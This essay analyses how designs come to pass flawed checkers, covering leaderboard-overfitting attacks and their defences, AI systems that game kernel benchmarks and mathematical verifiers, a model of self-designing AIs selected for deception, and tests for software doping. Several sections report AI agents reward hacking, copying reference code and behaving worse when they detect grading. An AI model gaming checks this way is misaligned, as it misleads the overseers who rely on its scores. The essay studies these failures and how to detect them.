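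## What each route needs to know about the checker

A carmaker that reads the rules of a future emissions test can prepare a car for it before any laboratory has run the test. Blind selection can't do this, because it adapts only to scores that a checker has already given. But a manager who picks fuel-saving devices by their test results doesn't need to know why one scores better than another.

| | Blind selection | Modelling designer |
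|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of the checker** | None | What it measures and how it reaches a verdict |
| **Knowledge of reality** | None | Better than the simulator's on at least one point |
| **Aim** | A high score | Something to gain from the difference between the score and reality |
| **Scores** | Feedback on many candidates | None, if the designer's model is good |
| **Attempts** | Enough for the bad design to turn up | One or a few |
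| **Route to the bad design** | Variation that can produce it, usually through small changes that each raise the score | The skill to predict what will pass and build it in one go |

Feldt's search met all the requirements for selection without access to the simulator's code. Its programs varied, it received about 200,000 scores in a full run, and programs that braked too hard were easy to find by chance.

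A modelling designer needs to know something about reality that the simulator gets wrong. An engineer who had learned everything about braking from Feldt's simulator would believe that enormous forces are harmless, and would submit the destructive brake in good faith. The knowledge can be ordinary; for the Passat's steering check, it was only that drivers turn the wheel on the road.

Knowing about a flaw in the checker does no harm without the aim of exploiting it. An engineer who discovers the overflow and gains nothing from it is the best person to report it. Volkswagen had something to gain, because its software reduced wear on the exhaust filters.

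A designer who only wants to pass the tests needs to know less about reality. Suppose a brake maker learns that the tests never include wind. The maker can save money by leaving out whatever keeps the aircraft straight in a crosswind, without working out how the brake will eventually fail.

### How much a score gives away

Machine-learning competitions make feedback measurable. Kaggle, which runs such competitions, gives contestants questions but hides the answers. Contestants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant can climb the leaderboard without looking at the questions.

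Suppose there are n hidden answers, each yes or no. A list of random guesses will get about half of them right, but rarely exactly half. The standard deviation of its score is 1/(2√n), which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 answers. The contestant submits k random lists and notes their scores. If a list scores below half, the contestant reverses every answer in it, so a list that was 48% right becomes 52% right. After this step the average list is right on a fraction

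½ + 0.4/√n

of the answers, because a normally distributed quantity lies on average 0.8 standard deviations from its mean. For 1,000 answers that is only 51.3%.

The contestant then combines the lists, answering each question as the majority of them do. For any one question, the expected number of correct votes exceeds half of k by 0.4k/√n, and the standard deviation of that number is about √k/2. The first divided by the second is 0.8 × √(k/n), so the combined list's expected score is approximately

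Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table gives this score for two sizes of hidden set, along with the expected score on new questions.

| Lists submitted | Score with 1,000 hidden answers | Score with 100,000 hidden answers | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 50.3% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 53% | 50% |
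| 10,000 | 99% | 60% | 50% |

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated the attack on 1,000 hidden answers. The score climbed from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions, close to the formula's 0.79. Blum and Hardt's original version discards the lists that score below 0.5 instead of reversing them. That leaves half as many votes, so by the same reasoning the score after 1,000 submissions would be about 0.71.

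The contestant still has no real skill. The combined list fits the hidden answers only because the scores leaked information about them, and it does no better than a coin toss on any other question. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of the 12,000 answers. The combined list scored well on those 4,000 and close to 50% on the other 8,000.

The procedure contains no model of the questions or of what makes an answer right, so it is very close to blind selection. Its author only has to know that the score is the share of yes-or-no answers that are correct, since otherwise flipping the answers in a low-scoring list would make no sense. A contestant could do much the same thing innocently by averaging their best-scoring models so far.

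If the scores are exact, the contestant can more simply submit one list, then change one answer at a time and keep each change that raises the score. After about 100 submissions this method reaches only 55%, compared with 60% for the vote, but after 1,001 submissions every answer is right. Zheng shows that a contestant with two accounts can do this even if the leaderboard hides all scores and shows only exact ranks, because each correct change moves one account past the other.

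### Releasing less

Kaggle limited how often contestants could submit. It also rounded their scores to five decimal places, but that was far too fine to help. Blum and Hardt prove that the majority vote works as long as scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of hidden answers, so this rounding could hinder it only if n exceeded ten billion. Much coarser rounding does help, but it also hides most small improvements from honest contestants. If a checker with 1,000 answers rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, only about one random list in 600 gets a score other than 50%.

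Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder, a leaderboard that shows a contestant a new score only if it beats that contestant's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Even with no margin, only about seven of 1,000 random lists set a record on average, so the attacker has about seven useful lists to combine instead of 1,000. In the worst case, the leaderboard's error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n under this rule and with √(k/n) under the ordinary rule.

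Zheng estimates that the guarantee requires about 1,000 hidden answers to keep the error within ten percentage points, and about a million to keep it within one. The guarantee also depends on contestants having few accounts. Someone who opens a new account for every submission gets a score every time, because an account's first score is always a record.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found another way round the rule. An attacker who already knows the answers to some easy questions can hold them back and add a few at a time, so that new random guesses keep setting records. Hardt's remedy is to add random noise to the feedback. In simulations, noise about three times as large as the natural spread of the random lists' scores mostly neutralised the majority vote. Extending the formula above to noise of that size gives a score of 60% after 1,000 submissions instead of 79%. The attacker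 could still reach 79%, but would need 10,000 submissions.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) goes further and recommends a single-use test, which judges contestants only on examples for which the site has never reported a score. Kaggle already used a separate set of answers for its final ranking, so the attack could put a contestant high on the leaderboard temporarily but could not win a prize.

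Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, compared several of these defences. Their attacker proposed changes to a model, saw how each scored on 200 hidden examples, and could do this 8,000 times. They measured how much more the model seemed to improve on the hidden examples than it did on fresh ones, and counted the attack as successful if this gap exceeded 1.64. (The units are those of the model's prediction error.)

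| What the checker released | Gap | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Every score, on the same examples | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Every score, on a fresh subsample | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| New records only | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score at the end | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

A larger hidden set also stopped the attack. With ordinary scores, the attack succeeded in every run with up to 800 hidden examples and in none with 3,200 or more.

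*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) gives less comforting results for checkers that report on several criteria. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language model benchmarks, each covering five to ten tasks or categories. Their attacker used random rules to decide which of two existing models would answer each question, submitted up to 32,768 of these rules, and combined the promising ones by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. A richer version showed a submission's results on each task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on one.

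With the richer feedback, the attacker's final entry was a "false winner" in 95.2% of trials, coming first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones, compared with 48.5% with overall records alone. The final entry never came first on the held-out questions. The 90th-percentile score gap between reused and held-out questions, averaged over the four benchmarks, was 8.36 percentage points with richer feedback and 4.14 with records alone.

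Releasing only records stopped the attack completely in one paper and failed almost half the time in the other. The papers measure different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A false winner only has to beat the best real model, and on a crowded leaderboard a small gap is enough. Allouah and Duchi's main experiment also counted any improvement as a record, however small. When they required a margin of half a percentage point on one benchmark, the rate of false winners was 8.4% with overall records and 66.8% with the richer feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further, but they also hid real improvements.

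Scoring submissions on several criteria leaks more about the hidden set, because a submission gets feedback for being the best on any one of them. Allouah and Duchi prove that with a fixed number of criteria, the hidden set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the hidden set may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32. Feldt's brake simulator had four limits, so reporting the penalty for each one would have revealed more than reporting their sum.

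All these attacks are worst cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest one reason: contestants who use the leaderboard only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the records-only rule themselves. Contestants may also submit too rarely to overfit much. In one competition Blum and Hardt examined, 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, or about nine each, on a leaderboard with 3,600 hidden answers. If those answers had been yes or no, nine random lists would have raised a score from 50% to about 52%. The attack is also weaker when there are more than two possible answers. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt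 (2019) describe an attack whose gain shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of possible answers.

### When the simulator itself is wrong

The leaderboard attack exploits luck on a particular set of questions, so new questions expose it. A fault in a simulator, however, affects new tests too. Even if Feldt had saved 10,000 landings for one final test, the destructive brake would have passed them all.

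Releasing only record scores wouldn't have stopped the search either. The rule hides small differences that could be due to chance, but the overflow turned a failing score into a nearly perfect one, a gain larger than any sensible margin. A search that keeps its best candidate so far needs only a signal of whether the next one is better. In a small experiment with an AI agent working in a long loop, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) found that accept-or-reject verdicts were almost as useful as full numerical scores. Average output was 110.0 with the verdicts and 113.0 with the scores.

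Against this kind of fault, limiting the number of verdicts matters more than limiting their detail. The required limit depends on how easily the search can reach the bad design.

### Keeping the checker secret or keeping the scores back

Suppose Feldt's team keeps the simulator, the test landings and the scoring rule secret but reports every score. The evolutionary search runs exactly as before, because it never used the secret information. But the engineer who wants a bad brake to pass had a plan that depended on being right about six facts. If secrecy cuts the chance of being right about each one from 90% to 60%, the brake's chance of passing falls from 53% to less than 5%.

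Under the opposite policy, the team describes the simulator fully but gives no scores, only one final verdict on one submission. The engineer's chance is still 53%. The search has nothing to select on, so it can do no better than submitting a random program.

So secrecy mainly hampers the modelling designer, and withholding scores mainly hampers selection. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence from a real system that selection can progress despite secrecy. It describes an evolutionary search in which AI agents write and improve machine-learning programs for old Kaggle competitions. The agents see a score for each program but never the answers behind it, and the system chooses its final program using data that played no part in the search. Its average standing among the human entrants still rose, from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72.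 This search was finding better programs, but hidden answers would be no more of an obstacle to a search that was exploiting a fault.

The contrast disappears if the designer can copy the checker. Someone who has the simulator's code can run it privately as often as they like, so a search doesn't need official scores. Carmakers can do the same with their own rollers and a published speed profile. Withholding scores therefore works against selection only if the designer can't build a good enough copy, and secrecy about the checker helps by making one harder to build.

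An imperfect copy is useful to the designer only if it shares the official checker's errors. For example, most of the protein sequences that a long search had fitted to AlphaFold2 would have failed if the official checker had been RoseTTAFold2. But two simulators that store forces in the same way might both contain Feldt's overflow, and a brake design fitted to one would then pass in the other.

Hiding how a checker works from an experienced designer is also hard. An engineer who has never seen the brake simulator could still guess that it advances time in short steps, leaves out the wind and stores each force with limited precision, because many simulators do.

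Some openness can improve a modelling designer's behaviour. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) put two AI coding agents in the same loop and told them to improve a score on recordings of Quran recitation. One agent limited itself to general solutions even when they scored worse. The other did whatever lowered the error, including memorising the examples it was scored on. One paragraph disclosing the existence, but not the contents, of a held-out set of examples stopped the memorising. Blind selection would have continued as before, because it cannot read a disclosure and respond to it.

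### Learning about the checker from its scores

Some designers start with a poor model of the checker and use the checker's scores to improve that model. Changing one answer in a list is an experiment of this kind, because the resulting score shows whether the new answer is right. An engineer could test the brake simulator in the same way by submitting two brakes that differ only in how hard they press on the drums. If the one that presses harder scores much better, the engineer has good evidence that the simulator handles large forces incorrectly, even without having seen its code.

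A blind search that received the same two scores would only keep the more violent brake. The engineer can draw a general conclusion from them and apply it to a different aircraft, or to a flaw made of several parts that are useless on their own, and may then need no more scores.

Even a bare pass or fail can help a designer who is nearly right. Suppose each of the engineer's six assumptions has only one plausible alternative. If the first brake fails, the engineer can submit six more, each with a different assumption reversed. One of the seven will work if at most one assumption was wrong, which raises the chance of success from 53% to 89%. Seven verdicts would give a blind search almost no help. If the checker identifies which assumptions led to a failure, the engineer never needs more than two submissions.

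For such a designer, a limit on submissions has to be very strict. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine AI agents research how to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's supervision. The researchers removed the answers from the agents' working environment, and a remote program scored each set of predictions the agents submitted. The agents still found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Limiting submissions suppressed this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit practical for the research, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and exploited the scoring in the same ways.

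Other systems seem to need no repeated scoring. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that leading AI models sometimes maximise a benchmark's score without doing the intended task, and that they do so without overfitting to the benchmark.

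## Designs written by language models inside a search

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, runs a search that only compares scores, but the designs come from a language model that can understand how they are scored. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The language model rewrites parts of the better programs found so far, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the high-scoring ones are used in the next round.

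Feldt's search had a similar loop, but it altered programs at random. A language model can read the description, work out what would score well and change several parts of a program at once. Together, a language model and a search can find exploits that either alone would usually miss. A random search needs about a trillion tries to find the earlier flaw made of six changes. Suppose a language model that can roughly predict how the checker behaves writes all six changes together once in 100 attempts. A single request will usually produce a program without the exploit, but a search that requests 500 programs has a chance of over 99% of getting it at least once. If the program with the exploit outscores the programs without it, the search keeps it and gives it back to the model to build on. The model's wrong predictions about the checker do little harm, because the search discards the attempts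 that fail.

AlphaEvolve is often used in what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, where the language model writes programs that each run their own search, which may try millions of mathematical objects within a time limit. These inner searches could find an exploit as blindly as Feldt's search did, even though a language model wrote the programs that run them.

### Programs that only seemed fast

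Much of the evidence comes from kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. These chips do most of the computing for modern AI, and engineers want faster kernels for them. To check a new kernel, they run it and a reference program on the same inputs, compare the outputs and time both.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster kernels, with measured speed as the reward. Across 250 tasks, its programs ran on average 3.12 times as fast as the reference. But during training the model also learned to exploit a loophole in how the benchmark measured time. Programs that used the loophole appeared to run 18 times as fast, although the calculation itself ran no faster.

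Scores influence this model in two ways. Training uses them to make the model more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones, which requires no understanding of why those programs scored well. The prompt also includes earlier programs with their speedups and an instruction to analyse why some are faster. If one of those programs exploits the clock, the model might copy it without noticing anything odd, or it might work out what is wrong with the clock.

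In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), Lin, Modi and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA ran an AI agent on 235 kernel tasks and flagged 14.5% of its submissions as attempts to game the evaluator. While building the benchmark, they had already tried the agent on every candidate task and removed those where it could get a high score by exploiting an ambiguity in the problem's definition.

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents. One planned improvements, several wrote and tested programs in parallel, and another merged the best results. People set the rules and redirected the work when it stalled, but did not review the code. In early runs on one task, the agents sometimes reported speedups of more than 1,000-fold because the benchmark repeated its inputs and the programs returned stored answers instead of recalculating them. The final program for that task,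 written under rules against such shortcuts, was about 93 times as fast as the reference.

A huge speedup can also be legitimate. Luo and colleagues report a genuine 1,101-fold speedup on another task, selecting the 2,048 highest-scoring items from a list. In more than half of the 128 test cases, no list had more than 2,048 items. The new program skipped the scoring in those cases, while the reference did the full calculation anyway.

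### When cheating is the only thing that works

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kevin* how training can make an exploit common even if the model rarely writes it at first. Their checker gave a program zero if its output was wrong, and otherwise 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference program. A small model they trained often returned the reference program instead of writing a new one. The copy was correct and ran at the reference's speed, so it scored 1.3.

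The model wrote 16 programs for each task. Training adjusted each program's score by subtracting the average of the 16 and dividing by their standard deviation. The adjusted score determined how strongly training encouraged or discouraged programs of that kind. If one program is a copy and the other 15 fail, the copy's adjusted score is nearly 4. If eight of the other 15 are honest programs that match the reference's speed, the copy's adjusted score is about 0.9. Training therefore encourages the same cheat more than four times as strongly when the model can't do the task honestly.

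Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable model partly for this reason. The new model still did less than they wanted. It sped up the simple steps of a calculation and left the computationally heavy one to the reference code. They then added a stricter rule that scored such programs zero.

Baronio and colleagues treated the more capable model's ability as a remedy for the copying, which fits their explanation that selection spread the copies. If understanding the checker were the main cause, that model might have been expected to copy more. The two models differ in many other ways, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability.

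### High scores from weak verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the verifier (the evaluator) instead of solving the problem. One kind of loophole arises when a condition has to hold everywhere but the verifier tests it only at certain points. A function that is supposed to be positive can then pass at every tested point and be negative in between. Feldt's simulator had a similar weakness between its time steps.

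Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Exploits were a frequent cause of failure, and Bäuerle and colleagues say these can be "particularly ingenious" because a language model writes the changes. In one user's experiment, the system redefined a basic quantity that the score depended on. Before each search, another AI system checked the experiment's setup for known kinds of loophole. It caught common ones, but new exploits still emerged during the searches.

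In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the mathematician Gergely Bérczi describes a series of about eleven AlphaEvolve experiments in detail. Bérczi studies a process that repeatedly modifies geometric shapes to remove sharp points and other irregularities. To prove that such a process ends, mathematicians look for a formula that ranks each stage, with the rank falling as the shape gets simpler. Bérczi built a simplified simulator of the process and had AlphaEvolve search for a formula.

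In the first few runs, some formulas used information about how far the process had gone. Such a formula can decrease as the process advances without measuring whether the shape is any simpler. Bérczi then restricted what the formulas could use and changed the scoring. A later 24-hour run produced a formula with a perfect score on all 71 test cases, but the AI model GPT-5.2 Pro found a case outside the test set where it failed. Bérczi expanded the set to 100 cases, including that one, and about four more hours of searching produced a formula that passed them all.

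The successful formulas still use some information about earlier modifications. Bérczi considers this legitimate because established methods for simpler versions of the problem also track earlier modifications. Whether using this information is an exploit depends on what the formula is supposed to measure, so nobody could tell from the code alone.

### Telling the routes apart in a mixed system

A researcher could test whether the exploit appears before any feedback by asking the model for several hundred programs without showing it any scores or training it on them. If some of the programs contain the exploit, the later search can't have created it. Earlier training might have, because a model trained against many other checkers may have picked up habits that happen to work on this one.

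How often the exploit appears before and after the search is also evidence of where it came from. If 1% of programs contain it before the search and 60% do afterwards, the model could already write it, and selection made it common. If it appears only after feedback, selection may have built it gradually, or the model may have inferred the checker's flaw from the scores, like the engineer who compared two brakes.

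The artificial speedup in *CUDA-L1* emerged during training on scores, so it doesn't show what the model would have written before that training. The model receives feedback both through training and through past scores in its prompt, and removing the scores from the prompt while keeping the training would help to separate the two effects. In *Kevin*, training could reinforce copying only after the model had written at least one copy, so the first copy came before any reward for copying, though not necessarily before all feedback.

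Another test is to withhold the checker's code and description from the model but still give it the scores. If the exploit disappears, it probably depended on knowing how the checker works. If it still appears, the scores alone may have been enough to find it. The test is harder to interpret when the benchmark is public, because the model may have read about it or seen its code during training.

Luo and colleagues blame the false speedups on agents being able to see the whole codebase. This is plausible, but they didn't repeat the runs with the benchmark's code hidden. They also didn't test whether the exploit appeared before feedback or whether the agents' reasoning referred to the checker. They then added a rule against such shortcuts to every agent's instructions. If the instructions alone had stopped the exploit, that would suggest the agents understood what they were doing, because a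 blind search can't read a rule. But people also enforced the rule, which may have changed which programs survived.

Georgiev and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for a legitimate result. They asked AlphaEvolve to find small sets of points of a certain kind, first without hints and then after telling it what size was possible. It never reached that size without the hint, but it improved at once when given the hint and eventually got there. The scoring was the same, so information in the prompt clearly affected what the search found. Researchers could make the same comparison for an exploit by replacing the hint with a description of the checker.

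Bérczi's remedy doesn't show whether the language model planned the exploit or stumbled on it, because it took information away from the formulas, which would block the exploit in either case. The exploits turned up in the first few runs, but those runs already included scoring, so their timing doesn't show that they came before feedback.

The model's written reasoning may provide more direct evidence. If it describes a flaw in the checker and then proposes a program to exploit it, a modelling designer probably chose the program. If it doesn't mention a flaw, that is weaker evidence, because the reasoning may leave out what influenced the choice. In an investigation of an AI evaluation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, the reason agents most often gave for joining an attack was to learn how they were scored (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’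 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Bäuerle and colleagues drew on interviews, discussions and records of the experiments, which show what users noticed. They report neither a comparison without feedback nor one without a description of the checker, and they don't list the model's reasoning among their data. The 14.5% figure from *SOL-ExecBench* counts flagged submissions, so it can't show whether the agent planned an exploit or kept one that happened to score well. The loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues describe could also have arisen either way, particularly in search mode.

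### When both capability and deception pay

So far the language model has either stayed the same during a search or been trained on its own results. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers AI systems that design their own successors. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing various new programs, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give its descendants. Designs spread if people give them more resources, for whatever reason.

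Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because programs may keep designing worse successors. But Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance η of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself, so the population can't lose a good design once it has found one.

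Harris then splits fitness into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D,

where f_C is the fitness a program gains from real capability and f_D is what it gains by deceiving its evaluators. Any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and programs pass the two on independently. A deceptive program is neither more nor less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. Under these assumptions, the population's averages for both parts approach their highest reachable values.

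Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 points to a program's total and deception at most 3, so the highest possible total is 13. If the population's average total has risen to 12.9, deception must contribute at least 2.9 points on average. As the average approaches 13, the share of honest programs in the population must approach zero.

The model treats a system that works out what its evaluators want to hear the same as one with a habit that happens to impress them, if both gain the same resources. Blind selection can therefore favour systems that model their designers, and a rise in deception wouldn't show which of the two kinds of system had spread.

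The model's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that capability and deception don't compete. Suppose instead that each program has ten units of effort to divide between them. The fittest program is completely honest if a unit spent on deception adds half as much fitness as a unit spent on capability, but puts everything into deception if it adds twice as much. The model also leaves out programs that change how they design successors after watching how people behave, which a modelling designer might do.

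Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tasks instead of human judgment, which could remove the reward for deceiving people. Harris acknowledges that designs could still exploit the scoring. The graphics-chip benchmarks already rely mainly on automatic timing and comparison of outputs, and programs that were no faster still received high scores.

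## Detecting each route

A test can show whether a design behaves differently in reality without showing how the design passed the original check. For example, timing a graphics program with a second, independent clock will show whether it is actually fast, but not whether its author understood the fault in the first clock or simply kept whatever scored well.

An investigator can change the conditions and watch what the design does, examine how it is built, or read the records of whoever produced it.

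### Changing the simulator

An error-fitted design scores well because of a mistake in the simulator, so correcting the mistake should lower its score. The investigator can test for this without knowing what the mistake is, by shortening the time step, using a more precise number format or changing how the simulator handles collisions. Each of these changes affects many possible errors at once, and a sound design should score about the same afterwards.

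Suppose a simulator stores each force in 16 bits, which can hold whole numbers up to 65,535. A brake that exerts a force of 65,536 units gets a perfect score, because the stored number rolls over to zero. With 32 bits, the simulator records the true force, and the brake fails. A brake that never exceeds 300 units scores the same in both versions.

A shorter time step would have exposed the twitching swimmers, because it would have removed most of their advantage while hardly affecting slow swimmers. The simplest method of stepping a simulation forward wrongly adds energy to any freely oscillating part. If the part oscillates at ω radians per second and each step lasts h seconds, every step multiplies its energy by 1 + ω²h². A fin that beats about once every three seconds (ω = 2) gains 4% more energy each second with 10-millisecond steps and 2% with 5-millisecond steps. A part that twitches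 ten times as fast multiplies its energy by about 50 every second with the longer step and by about 7 with the shorter one.

Changing the numerics can't restore physics that the simulator leaves out. The wing simulator did not model the air disturbed by the wing's previous stroke, and changing the step size would not have added it. Testing the design in a second simulator helps only if that simulator has different errors.

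A changed score can also be a false alarm. When Zhou and colleagues altered a collision threshold, an ordinary robot model succeeded more often, although nobody had fitted it to the old threshold. Investigators therefore need to run the same test on designs known to work in reality, to see how much their scores change. If ten proven brakes stay within 2% of their old scores and a new one drops from perfect to useless, the new one probably depended on an error. The test would give the same result whether a search found that brake or an engineer planned it.

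### Robust cleanness

To expose a design that recognises tests, an investigator has to change the cues that mark a test. Computer scientists use the term "software doping" for functions that a manufacturer hides in a product against the interests of its users or of society, and they have worked out what to look for. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) starts from the expectation that a small departure from an official test should change the result only slightly.

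They turn this into a contract. It names the standard inputs, such as the official test, and it specifies how to measure the distance between two inputs and between two outputs. It also sets two thresholds, κᵢ for inputs and κₒ for outputs. If a program P always gives the same output for the same input, it is robustly clean when, for every standard input i and every other input i′,

if d(i, i′) ≤ κᵢ, then d(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κₒ.

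The input i′ doesn't have to be a standard one. It only has to be close to one.

D'Argenio and colleagues describe an invented diesel car. Its throttle position x runs from 0 to 2, and the official test uses only positions up to 1. An honest controller injects x² units of cleaning fluid, and the car emits x³/(2x²), or x/2, units of nitrogen oxides. A doped controller also injects x² units up to position 1 but only x units beyond it, so the car then emits x²/2 units.

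With κᵢ = 2 and κₒ = 1, the contract compares every position in the test with every other position. The honest car never emits more than 1 unit, so none of its results differ by more than 1. The doped car emits 0.5 units at position 1 and 2 units at position 2, and this difference of 1.5 breaks the contract.

The verdict depends on the thresholds. If κᵢ is 0.5, the contract covers positions only up to 1.5, where the doped car emits 1.125 units. This is 0.625 more than at position 1, so the same program now counts as clean.

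The formal definition of robust cleanness leaves out intention because intention is so hard to establish. D'Argenio and colleagues recall that an update to the iPhone 6 disabled phones that unauthorised repairers had worked on. The cause was a software glitch, which a later fix removed, although the update had looked like a punishment for going elsewhere. A deliberate version could have behaved in exactly the same way. Checking a design for robust cleanness therefore tests its behaviour but cannot show which route produced it.

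### Driving a car almost as in the test

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the definition to a diesel Nissan NV200 on laboratory rollers. The standard input was the old European test cycle. A drive counted as close if its speed stayed within 15 kilometres per hour of the reference drive throughout. The car's nitrogen oxide emissions were then allowed to differ from those of the reference drive by up to 180 milligrams per kilometre.

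They drove the official cycle and two variations of it. One variation made four of the accelerations sharper, and the other added a continuous wobble of up to 5 kilometres per hour to the prescribed speed.

| Drive | Nitrogen oxides (mg/km) | Carbon dioxide (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Official cycle | 180 | 189 |
| Sharper accelerations | 204 | 186 |
| Wobbling speed | 584 | 182 |

The sharper accelerations added 24 milligrams, well within the contract's limit, but the wobble added 404, more than twice the permitted difference. The figure for the official cycle also disagreed with the car's data sheet, probably because the rig wasn't calibrated and the car hadn't had the manufacturer's usual preparation. This disagreement matters less here than in an official test, because the method compares the car with itself on the same rollers.

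A broken contract can have an innocent cause. Constant speeding up and slowing down might raise nitrogen oxide emissions in any diesel. The lower carbon dioxide figure means the car burned no extra fuel, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) advises testers to leave out drives whose much higher emissions have a physical explanation. It also reports stronger evidence from a drive that slightly reordered the city part of the cycle but left the faster part unchanged. Emissions rose significantly in the faster part.

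The same paper's version of the contract tolerates small shifts in time as well as in speed, to allow for human timing. When a car is gaining 3.6 kilometres per hour every second, a driver who is five seconds late is 18 kilometres per hour off the prescribed speed at each moment. A strict comparison would reject the drive, although the driver did everything correctly, only slightly late.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing, partly because testers can't try every drive. Another reason is that many systems can respond to the same input in more than one way. For these systems, the full definition also requires that anything the system can do in the standard test remains possible in similar drives. Biewer and colleagues note that testing can never confirm this, because each run shows only one of the possible responses.

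Choosing which drives to try is also hard when a person has to drive each one. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) recorded ordinary trips in two Audi A6 diesels and used the data to predict emissions from speed and acceleration. A program then searched for a drive close to the official cycle that would break the contract. For the older car, it found one that raised the prediction from 86 to 182 milligrams per kilometre, 8 more than the contract allowed. For the newer car, the largest rise found in 100 runs of the search was from 9 to 11.

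That search is itself blind selection against a simulator. It keeps the driving cycle with the worst predicted result, so a predicted failure could be a prediction error. The proposed remedy is to drive that cycle in the real car and refine the predictor if the car passes. The Audi figures come from before this step, so they are only predictions.

### Triggers far from every test

Robust cleanness constrains a design only near the standard tests, and Biewer and colleagues acknowledge that this neighbourhood is usually small. In the old European test cycle, the car often stands still. If a driver is going 50 kilometres per hour at any of those moments, the drive differs from the test by more than the threshold of 15 kilometres per hour, and the contract does not limit the car's emissions from then on. Almost every real trip passes the threshold early. A car that cleaned its exhaust only within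 the threshold would therefore satisfy the contract but pollute during almost all real driving.

Raising κᵢ brings more drives into the comparison. But even a car without cheating software emits different amounts on a city street and on a motorway, so κₒ has to rise too, which allows more cheating on drives similar to the test. D'Argenio and colleagues offer a variant in which the permitted difference in output depends on the distance between the inputs, so the contract can be strict near the test and more tolerant further away. This variant still requires someone to specify how much a car without cheating software would emit on a motorway.

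Testers can also miss a trigger that the contract counts as close to the standard test. In the Nissan contract, distance depended only on speed, so a drive at the official speeds with the steering wheel turned would be at zero distance from the standard test. A car that polluted more after the turn would break the contract, but neither of the two variations would have revealed this, because both changed only the speed.

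For an AI system, the cues may be words in a prompt. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of the company's Claude model on badly flawed tasks, where cheating often paid off. The model also cheated on other graded tasks. Outside graded tasks, it behaved as well as the ordinary version and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet. But it would do such things when it was told in a prompt that it was being graded and its environment contained a clearly visible grader.

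This model behaved worse when it detected signs of a test, the opposite of what the diesel cars did. Evaluators who disguised every test as ordinary use would have missed the problem. Changing cues works best when evaluators remove signs of a test from some trials and add them to others.

### Looking inside the design

A design that recognises the test must contain something that responds to it, and an inspector can sometimes find this, as Contag and colleagues did in the diesel firmware. A design fitted to the simulator's error contains nothing of this kind, so an inspector who doesn't already know the error has little to look for.

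Finding a condition doesn't show what it is for, because engine software contains many legitimate ones. It also doesn't prove that anyone planned it, because conditions can evolve without a planner, as they did in Ofria's first organisms.

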